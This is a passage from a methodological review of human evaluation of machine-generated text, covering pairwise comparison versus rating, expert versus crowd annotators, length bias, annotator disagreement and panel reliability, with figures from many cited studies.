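The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau, and the table gives its average over the 30 tasks. The gap between the methods is much wider on this measure than on the win rate because the correlation pools many judgments. About 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task. If each has a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore made the overall order look nearly perfect, although single comparisons were only moderately accurate.

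Pooling helps a rubric only if its criteria reward the right things. Yang and colleagues compared how documents from different levels scored on the same criterion, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The result may therefore be due as much to these rubrics as to scoring in general.

The study also can't show whether attorneys agree more when they compare. Each attorney saw one of 50 versions of each document, and two attorneys compared the same pair only three times. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) has better evidence on agreement. In that study, eight people agreed more with each other, and worked faster, when they compared image captions than when they rated them.

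### Why the team constructed the quality levels

Testing the two methods against each other requires a standard for which text is better that is independent of both. If rubric scores had been the standard, the rubric would have won by definition, as comparison would have if the standard had been attorneys' preferences. Yang and colleagues instead set the order of quality in advance through the instructions they gave the model.

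This leaves open whether the "excellent" documents were better in the ways that matter to a client. An attorney with over 30 years' experience judged the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. But all six qualities varied together. Real documents are more often mixed, for example thorough but unclear, and no attorneys judged documents like that in the study.

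The excellent documents were also typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Anyone who always picked the longer document would have far outscored the attorneys.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the attorneys for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate version had about 3,000.

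The excellent documents won 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the later ones. If length helped them in the original comparisons as much as it hurt them in the later ones, it accounts for half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. That is about 66% of their original 20.3-point lead over an even split. The other 7 points would give them a win rate of 57% against documents of equal length.

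This split is rough because, with only 12 attorneys, the share of the lead unrelated to length could be between 6% and 57%. The length effect is also not all bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting a document to a word count may change more than its length. Even so, the 66.9% win rate overstates how well attorneys could recognise quality apart from length. Studies of continuations usually avoid this problem by matching the lengths.

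### Missing levels, sizes and ties

A comparison doesn't show how good either text is. A system can win 70% of its comparisons because it writes well or because its rival writes badly. Researchers can partly fix this by including human continuations as a common opponent, as Welleck and colleagues did. However, a win rate against human writing is still a relative measure.

A plain choice also does not record the size of the difference, because a narrow preference and an overwhelming one both count as one win. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected judgments of answers to open-ended questions, had annotators mark each preference as strong or weak. It also collected ratings from 1 to 5, with 25 people scoring each answer. Collecting ratings as well as preferences costs more, but the ratings show whether the preferred text was good.

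The number of pairs to compare rises quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, whereas a rating study needs only ten sets of scores. Estimating a ranking from a sample of the pairs reduces the work, and two systems form only one pair. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than having annotators mark the errors in each one.

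Some qualities may not come in degrees. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), annotators struggled to say which of two reasonable model-written next lines in a dialogue was more reasonable. The team concluded that forcing a choice added noise and lowered agreement, and switched to asking whether a line was reasonable, yes or no. Allowing ties might also have helped. The result is a warning mainly for studies that ask about one narrow quality, since "Which is better?" is a broader question than "Which is more reasonable?"

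### Five methods for judging chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five evaluation methods on the same chatbots and found that no method was best overall. Crowd workers compared or rated either single replies or whole dialogues. The fifth method used dialogues that each chatbot had held with itself. For the question about general preference, the table gives the win rate of the chatbot that the team expected to be better. To get win rates from ratings, the team repeatedly drew ratings of each chatbot at random and counted how often each chatbot's rating was higher.

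| Expected advantage | Compare replies | Compare dialogues | Compare self-chats | Rate replies | Rate dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Comparing replies worked best when one chatbot had no training on dialogue and often replied with nonsense. The 93% is also partly a result of the scoring, which counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more turns. The share of individual turns won was 82%. Rating whole dialogues was slightly better than comparing replies at distinguishing a large model from a small one.

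Smith and colleagues treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method, which assumes that the expected winner was better. That assumption is doubtful in the first row, where the two chatbots were the same model with and without a minimum reply length. The team suggests that seeing the replies side by side made the length difference more obvious. If longer replies were not better, the high win rates in that row show a weakness of comparison.

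Workers' ratings varied so much from day to day that the team had to collect ratings for all the chatbots at the same time. A difference between this month's average score and one published last year may therefore reflect a change in the workers rather than in the chatbots.

### Superficial differences and automatic judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether comparison magnifies superficial differences in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, but with language models rather than people as judges. They took the answer a judge had rejected and made it sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two, and in about 9% when it scored each separately.

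In another test, the answers followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. When judges compared two answers, they declared a tie at most 7% of the time, but when they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score at least 85% of the time. Scoring could still detect differences in quality. When the team made a faulty answer sound confident, scoring identified the better answer about as often as before, while comparison became much less accurate.

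The results for automatic judges in JudgmentBench seem to support the opposite conclusion. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested chose the higher-level document more often by comparison than by rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 89% of the time by comparison and 46.5% by rubric. But the higher-level document was nearly always longer, so a judge that favored longer documents would also have scored well. Both results are consistent with comparison making judges more responsive to any visible difference, whether or not it matters.

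People may not respond to style the way these models do. The closest human evidence is the chatbot study's test of reply length, where the wordier version won 74% to 82% of the time in direct comparisons and 55% to 58% in ratings.

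## The view that reliable judgments need expert readers

Many researchers want judges with relevant training, such as English teachers, editors or writers, because length or a confident tone may sway some readers more than others. They argue that the serious faults in generated text are mostly in its content, not its grammar, and that finding them takes slow reading and practice. Crowd platforms pay by the task, which rewards speed, and a worker's record there is weak evidence of how well they read.

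### Ratings from Mechanical Turk

The turning point was *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). It surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used crowd workers from the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. Of these, 32 omitted what qualifications the workers needed, 35 what they were paid, and 14 how many people rated each text.

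The team then tried the most common design in the survey. Three workers scored each story on its own from 1 to 5, instead of comparing pairs. People had written one set of stories and GPT-2 the other, in response to 200 prompts from a writing forum on Reddit. No story was longer than 150 words. All the workers in the table below had an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 accepted tasks, and were located in an English-speaking country.

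| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers shown both, human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers shown both, GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
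| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The first three rows cover the same 200 human stories, scored by new workers each day. A researcher using the day 2 scores would have concluded that people write more likable stories than GPT-2, while one using the day 3 scores would have found a tie. Agreement was also unstable, with a Krippendorff's alpha for coherence of 0.14 on day 1, −0.03 on day 2 and 0.13 on day 3.

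Many workers cannot have read the stories properly. Reading 150 words takes nearly 40 seconds at an ordinary speed, not counting the time needed to decide on the four scores. On average, 42% of the ratings in an experiment (range 20% to 72%) came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. The problem was hard to see from Mechanical Turk's own timer, which keeps running while a worker has several tasks open. It showed an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker whose true average was 22.

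### English teachers on the same stories

Three English teachers scored all 400 stories. They rated the human stories clearly higher than the machine-written ones on everything except grammar, although they saw the two sets a week apart and did not know that a machine had written the second. Ratings from three certified teachers on Upwork later showed the same pattern. Karpinska and colleagues urged researchers to use experts whenever possible, and the later evaluations of RankGen and kNN-LM used them.

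The comparison gives the teachers an advantage unrelated to expertise. The same three teachers scored both sets, but different workers scored each set, and one group may have been stricter than the other. When workers saw the human story and the GPT-2 story together, they also told them apart, with gaps of 0.44 points on coherence, 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability, each roughly two-thirds of the teachers' gap. Annotators always see both texts in a pairwise comparison, so these results are weaker evidence against using crowd workers for pairwise comparisons than for single ratings.

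Raters' attention may also matter more than their training. After the team removed the fast workers from day 2, the remaining scores for human stories were close to the teachers' on coherence (4.33 against 4.38), relevance (3.74 against 3.82) and likability (3.67 against 3.69). The teachers remained much more generous only on grammar. These figures cover only one day and only the human stories.

The teachers found machine text hard to judge. They spent an average of 70 seconds on each human story and 87 on each GPT-2 story, partly because they kept trying to work out what strange passages were meant to say. Their agreement on coherence was low, with an alpha of 0.14 for human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, no better than the workers' on day 1. They agreed fairly well (0.54) on whether a GPT-2 story was relevant to its prompt, and many of those stories plainly were not. As a group, the teachers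 reliably separated the two sources, but they often disagreed about individual stories.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. Some disagreements were slips that one of them corrected on rereading. Others came from differences in general knowledge, or from uncertainty about whether slang counts as bad grammar. They eventually agreed on about 80% of the stories. A meeting like this can clear up misreadings, but the revised scores are no longer independent, so researchers should calculate agreement from the scores given before the meeting.

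Expert ratings need not cost much more than Mechanical Turk ratings. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. If a researcher has to discard 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings, each usable one costs about 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for the first group of teachers and 44 cents for the Upwork teachers.

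### A few minutes of training

If experts do better because they know what to look for, researchers might be able to teach crowd workers the same thing. Clark, August and colleagues tested this on a different task in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the much larger GPT-3.

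The team then gave new workers one of three short lessons before they judged the GPT-3 texts:

| Training | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text in each | 53% |

Only the practice texts brought a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Agreement stayed very low, with an alpha of at most 0.11. Careless clicking cannot fully explain this, because the team had already discarded the work of nearly a fifth of participants for vague, copied or contradictory explanations.

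The lessons may have been too short. The teachers in the Mechanical Turk study said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their scores settled, while these workers practised on only three texts or three pairs. Longer experience seems to help. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that such people detect AI-generated text accurately. That skill comes from using the models rather than from a literature degree.

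Recognising machine-written text is a different task from recognising better text. A reader who can't tell which of two continuations came from a model may still see that one of them contradicts the prefix. The results of Clark and colleagues therefore show that a brief lesson does little to improve detection, but they are only weak evidence of how it would affect a preference task.

### Writers and general readers compare the same excerpts

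*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares expert and general readers most directly. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American programme. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the crowd platform Prolific. Both groups made forced choices between a human excerpt and an AI excerpt and gave reasons. The excerpts were literary texts of up to 450 words, not continuations.

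The writers and the models received the same prompt, which contained 20 passages by a well-known author, a description of that author's style and a summary of what the new excerpt should contain. In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only this prompt. Stronger models have since overtaken all three. In the second condition, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the collected books of each of 30 living authors. Readers said which excerpt was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer to the author's style. Three experts and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair.

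| Question and condition | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Experts' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuning | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompting | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuning | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

When the models had only a prompt, experts preferred the quality of the human writing, while general readers preferred that of the AI text. After fine-tuning, the experts also favoured the AI text, though by a smaller margin. A study using only one group would therefore have reached a conclusion about the prompted models that depended on which group it chose, and neither result could have been attributed to a small sample.

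The paper reports these preferences mainly as odds ratios. An odds ratio here is the odds that a reader chose the AI text divided by the odds that a reader chose the human text, so 1 means no preference. The experts' ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87 for quality and from 0.16 to 8.16 for style. The 8.16 corresponds to a split of 74% to 26% in favor of the AI text, which is a little under three to one, not eight to one. Dividing odds by their reciprocal squares them, which makes every preference look larger.

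Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a wider gap because they count majority votes. In the prompting condition, human writing won 82.7% of the 28 experts' majority votes but about 73% of their individual judgments.

### Skill or shared training

Both groups read the same pairs, so the experts' higher agreement cannot be due to easier texts. The experts may be better readers, or they may have learned the same rules about good writing. In the second case, their agreement shows only that those rules are widely taught.

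The panel members had similar backgrounds. They were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had taught undergraduate writing as part of their degrees. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argued that creative-writing programmes shaped American novelists' idea of good prose, first with the slogan "show, don't tell" and later with "find your voice". The experts had also written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they judged work by people from the same few programmes.

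Some evidence suggests that the experts were responding to real features of the text. When the models were only prompted, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently detection software labelled it AI-written, and the number of clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers did not mark such excerpts down. When the models were fine-tuned, the software rarely recognised the AI text and the experts' preference reversed, so loyalty to their fellow writers can't have been very strong. The experts' choices may still reflect taste as well as skill at noticing clichés, because minding a cliché depends partly on what a reader has learned to value. In their written reasons, experts concentrated on voice and technique, and general readers on clarity and flow.

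The same problem comes up outside fiction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings of supportive messages by experts and crowd workers. Median agreement between the two groups was only 0.33 (weighted kappa), and the crowd workers gave higher ratings. The paper suggests that the workers lacked training in the theories of empathy behind the rating scales. If so, the experts' skill as raters was partly familiarity with the scales.

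Relevant education does not guarantee agreement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates in English and psychology made forced choices between 60 pairs of short stories by recent models. Their alpha was 0.07, and any two readers made the same choice only 53.8% of the time. Each reader's median time was between 108 and 418 seconds a pair, so they were not rushing. An earlier study that used the same criteria reported an alpha of about 0.72, but it used ratings and its stories differed much more in quality.

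A panel of experts and non-experts can agree quite well. Five people, only two with professional experience of drama, compared drama scripts for *DramaGrow* (2026). Their kappa was 0.56, and all five agreed on 54 of the 96 pairs. Some pairs tested deliberate alterations to a script, which may have made the choice easier. A kappa from one study is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its annotators unless another group has judged the same texts.

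### What a low kappa hides

Readers can have a clear overall preference even when their agreement on individual pairs is low, as the general readers did here. Their kappa for quality was at most 0.12, but they chose the prompted AI text in 57% of 2,850 judgments and the fine-tuned text in 70% of 1,890.

A large panel can also make up for weak individual agreement. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be, predicts how closely the average vote of one panel would match that of a second panel of the same size:

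> repeatability = m × r ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

As in the margin-of-error calculation, m is the number of annotators per pair, and kappa can stand in for r, the correlation between their votes. For quality under prompting, the combined reliability is 0.68 for three experts with a kappa of 0.41 and 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08. If the study labelled votes by screen position, both figures fall to a little over 0.5 but remain close. So the combined judgments of 19 general readers can be about as repeatable as those of three experts, although the two panels would still give different answers.

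The larger panel may not save any money. The experts earned $7.50 for each judgment of quality, or $22.50 a pair. The general readers earned about $15 an hour, so 19 comparisons would cost about $24 if each took five minutes.

Some of the low agreement may also come from skimming. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but even two 200-word excerpts, about the shortest in the study, take around 100 seconds to read. Skimming might have distorted the result more than blind choices, which would have pulled it towards 50%, because skimmers might share a preference for whichever text was easier to skim.

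### Choosing and screening annotators

Approval ratings are a poor way to find careful readers. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers on Mechanical Turk have an approval rating of 98% or higher, because researchers seldom reject work. When they required an approval rating of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings they collected still came from workers who were too fast. They recommend measuring the time between submissions, limiting how many items each worker can do, and starting with a language test and some practice items.

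A test that resembles the real task is more informative than a worker's record. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) recruited Mechanical Turk workers to check summaries. The workers first had to pass an English comprehension test built from the same kinds of checks, and 5% to 10% of the questions in each task were hidden test questions with known answers. This works because a fact is either in a summary or not, whereas a comparison of two competent continuations may have no known answer.

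Who counts as an expert depends on what is being judged. The first three teachers in the Mechanical Turk study were qualified to teach English as a foreign language, which is good preparation for judging grammar but less obviously for judging fiction. MFA graduates can say what literary editors are likely to think of a passage, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that experts are not always representative of book buyers.

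Karpinska has since worked on *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people experience translated novels. For this reason, the team recruited 15 avid readers of fiction instead of translators or critics. The readers compared passages of about 300 words from a published translation and an AI translation, and gave a reason for each choice. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. To make sure the participants were reading, the team hid a passphrase in the instructions, recorded time on screen and ran an AI detector over the comments. The team replaced two people who read too fast and wrote too little.

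Those checks test whether someone did the work, not what they prefer. Researchers studying whether a model contradicts its prefix need people who catch contradictions, and they can find them with a test that has known answers. To learn which continuation the public would rather read, they need many ordinary readers who have read both texts. If they also require those readers to choose as experts would, they screen out the opinions the study is meant to measure.

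## The view that disagreement reflects real differences between readers

Screening annotators for agreement makes sense only if each pair has a right answer, and many literary judgments may not have one. If one careful reader values a clear sentence and another values an unexpected image, they can choose different continuations without either making a mistake. On this view, low agreement reflects real differences between readers, and taking a majority vote discards that information.

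### Two explanations for one win rate

Suppose system A writes plain prose and system B writes ornate prose. All readers read carefully, but 60% always prefer the plain text and 40% always prefer the ornate text. If new annotators judge each pair, A wins 60% of the judgments, and two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Now suppose instead that every reader prefers plain prose but carelessly chooses at random four times out of five. A gets all of the considered choices and half of the random ones, which is 20% + 40% = 60%, and two annotators again agree 52% of the time. The win rate and kappa are the same in both cases, but the right decision differs. Careless readers would all be happiest with A. If readers are divided, giving everyone A leaves two in five with the text they like less, so it would be better to offer both.

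A majority vote makes disagreement between readers harder to see, especially when there are many annotators. If 60% of readers prefer A and 40% prefer B, A wins 65% of the pairs with three annotators per pair and 98% with 101.

### Reader types in *The Reader is the Metric*

Some studies find that readers prefer AI stories to human ones, and others find the reverse. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences between readers largely explain the conflict. They combined five existing datasets with 1,471 texts, which were short stories and film synopses rather than continuations. The 101 readers were business students, creative-writing students, two groups of literary experts, and ten crowd workers. AI texts won 58% of the comparisons among the business students, 23% among the creative-writing students, and 13% and 2% in the two expert groups.

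The readers had scored the texts one at a time. Marco and colleagues added up each reader's scores for a text and treated any two texts with different totals as a pair. They used software to measure 17 features of every text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, readability, spread of topics, number of rhetorical devices, swings in sentiment and how predictable the wording was to a language model. For each reader, they trained a separate classifier to predict from these features which text in a pair the reader had preferred. They then sorted the readers into two groups according to which features had the most influence on their classifiers' predictions.

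The business students and crowd workers were mostly in a "surface-focused" group, for whom the best predictors were sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most of the experts were in a "holistic" group, for whom the best predictors included the spread of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment. The creative-writing students were divided between the two groups.

Each group of readers judged different texts, which weakens this evidence. One expert panel compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4, which were far more cheerful (average sentiment 0.78, against 0.05 for Pron). A critic who preferred Pron for his plots would therefore appear to care about sentiment, because sentiment easily distinguishes the two writers. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, which leave little room to develop themes, so their classifiers could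 hardly have detected an interest in themes.

Another problem with the vocabulary finding is that the averages for the business students' texts are negative (−646 for human synopses and −239 for AI ones), which is impossible for a measure that divides a text's length by a count. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives better evidence that readers differ, because its experts and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the same excerpts.

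### What divides people who judge chatbot replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a study of annotator disagreement in two datasets of chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, with four annotators comparing each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each reply separately. Pairs counted as diverging if annotators preferred different replies, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

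The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten possible causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
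| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table can't establish that, because none of the ten causes it lists is annotator carelessness, and the errors in the last row are the chatbot's. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves by looking at the replies. If two people click at random on a long reply and a short one, they will often disagree, and a researcher who later looks for a reason will find the difference in length.

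Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. These splits are more telling than milder disagreement because indifferent people have little reason to report strong preferences, although careless ones might.

Annotators comparing continuations probably disagree for a different mix of reasons. Researchers usually match the texts' lengths, which removes the most common cause in the table, and refusals seldom come up. Aesthetic taste probably matters more. A story's opening can also be ambiguous in the way a request can, so one annotator may expect a mystery and another a romance.

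Automatic judges can hide these divisions as thoroughly as a majority vote does. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the MultiPref replies, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and in 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

### How agreement changes with the texts and the question

How much readers disagree depends heavily on which texts they compare, so disagreement is not simply a trait of readers. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), professional writers compared model-written next chapters of recent novels after reading the previous chapter and notes on the plot and characters. In early trials, they almost always preferred the real chapter to a model's, and a larger model's chapter to a smaller one's.

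Gurung and Lapata measured agreement only on the comparison they expected to be closest, between chapters that one model wrote with and without planning first. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, compared texts that differed far more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro assemble stories, called Frankentexts, mostly by copying passages from unrelated human books. Annotators read each Frankentext beside a story that the same model wrote in the ordinary way, then rated both from 1 to 7. Each study measured agreement with three annotators and 20 pairs.

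| Question | Next chapters (Fleiss' kappa, choices) | Frankentexts (Krippendorff's alpha, ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Creativity | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Development | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Characters | 0.10 | not asked |
| Language | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Overall | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Annotators agreed least about language in one study and most about it in the other, so people can sometimes agree about language. In the first study, the two sets of chapters had similar vocabularies, which gave annotators little basis for choosing between them. In the second, the Frankentexts contained other people's sentences and changed tone abruptly, so the difference was hard to miss.

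The columns are not directly comparable, because alpha for ratings counts close scores as partial agreement, while kappa for choices has no partial agreement. Both samples are also very small. Three people guessing on 20 pairs could easily produce a kappa between −0.2 and 0.2, so even the highest values for the chapters are barely distinguishable from guessing, and the order of the questions might change with another 20 pairs.

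A larger study of chatbot replies supports the point about closeness. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) had about nine people rate each of two replies to 100 prompts, and collected ratings from GPT-4o separately. When GPT-4o's ratings of the two replies were far apart, a single person's ratings favoured the same reply as the whole panel's for 76% to 78% of prompts. When GPT-4o's ratings were close, this agreement fell to 49% to 52%, about chance.

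How much annotators agree can depend on the question they are asked, even when the texts stay the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, which is not a preference task. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Form is easy to see, whereas similarity of meaning depends on which differences a reader thinks are important.

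### How people read when they disagree

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 crowd workers read 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The screen blurred all the text except what was under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person read, in what order and for how long. Three people judged each pair. Their alpha was 0.25, and they chose the same reply as the dataset's original annotator 59% of the time.

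Skimming probably didn't cause most of the disagreement, because people who disagreed read almost exactly as much of the text as people who agreed, pausing on 57% of the words compared with 58%. People who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two replies. People who agreed were more likely to reread something. Rereading was usually a final look at the reply the person was about to choose.

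Slow reading and going back and forth suggest hesitation. Hesitation doesn't fit careless clicking or firmly opposed tastes, since someone who always prefers plain prose has no need to keep checking. The most likely explanation is that many of the disputed pairs were close. But the differences are small, and the study can't show whether hesitation led to disagreement or difficult pairs caused both. The statistical tests also treated pairs of annotators as independent, although each person appeared in many of them, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

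### Inattention, indifference and passing preferences

The main argument against this view is that annotators have to answer even when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the human judgments that companies use to train chatbots. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions asked months apart and found that many were only weakly related. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had answered anyway.

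Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a lasting taste from a preference formed on the spot. Someone comparing two continuations may choose one for its striking image, but on another day notice its clumsy dialogue and choose the other. Both choices are sincere, but neither shows a lasting taste. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one text is clearly better, and expect most of the trouble to arise with unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

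In one dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. But the people removed may also have held different views from those who remained, so some of the change may reflect the loss of real opinions.

Annotators may also understand the question differently. One might take "Which continuation is better?" to mean which one fits the prefix, and another might take it to mean which one is more enjoyable. Two readers with identical tastes might then disagree every time, and repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding, because each would answer consistently. Rewording the question can reduce this kind of disagreement, but it won't remove differences in taste, such as a preference for ornate prose over plain prose.

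### Studies that can tell taste from error

In the example of plain and ornate prose, collecting one vote from each person can't distinguish divided readers from careless ones. Collecting several votes from the same person can:

| What the researcher collects | Divided readers | Careless readers |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from each of 101 people on a pair | About 61 for plain | About 61 for plain |
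| Two votes from one person on the same pair | Same choice every time | Same choice 52% of the time |
| Votes from one person on ten pairs | Plain 10 times or never | Usually plain 4 to 8 times |

Having the same readers judge the same pairs twice is the most direct test of this view. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%).

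These figures limit how much agreement to expect between different people. Suppose everyone has a favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. They will repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with the same favourites will also agree only 68% of the time, so almost a third of their judgments will conflict even though their tastes are the same. RankGen's annotators agreed with one another 67% of the time. They read different texts and may have been more consistent, but their disagreements don't prove that their tastes differed unless we know how consistent they were.

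A repeated pair should appear in reverse order and after a delay, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, so that people don't just remember their answer. That study also included pairs of identical texts to check whether annotators were paying attention.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a test of a reader's consistency that doesn't require repeating any comparisons. Someone who prefers text 1 to text 2, and text 2 to text 3, should also prefer text 1 to text 3. The test suits studies that compare three systems on the same prefix, but passing on a single set of three texts is weak evidence of consistency, because a person choosing at random will pass 75% of the time. A careful reader can also fail by changing criteria, for example by judging two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

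With many annotators judging each pair, a researcher can estimate precisely how opinion divides. If the split is 90 to 10 on some pairs and even on others, the researcher can look for what the evenly split pairs have in common. An even split alone could mean that readers are divided or that they don't care. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer their choice helps to distinguish the two.

To find lasting tastes, a researcher needs many pairs from each person and a prediction to test, such as that a reader who chose the ornate text in all of the first ten pairs will also choose it in the next ten. Predictions from a reader's own earlier choices should be more accurate than predictions from the group's majority. Even then, the pattern may not be a taste, because someone who always picks the text with shorter paragraphs to save effort is as predictable as someone who likes plain prose. The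 researcher therefore still has to check that people read both texts.

### What averaging can and cannot recover

If disagreement is mostly error, the remedy is more annotators. Broukhim and colleagues measured how much they help. Participants used a slider to rate individual chatbot replies from 1 to 100, with some reading the replies and others hearing them. For written replies, the reliability of one person's ratings was 0.241, where 1 would mean that differences between the replies accounted for all the variation in scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, introduced above for panels of experts and general readers, predicts the reliability of nine people's average:

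> (9 × 0.241) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.241) = 2.169 ÷ 2.928 = 0.74

The study's own estimate was 0.738, with an average of 8.9 people per reply. By the same formula, three people would give 0.49 and four would give 0.56. Reaching 0.90 would take 29 people, because each additional person adds less than the one before.

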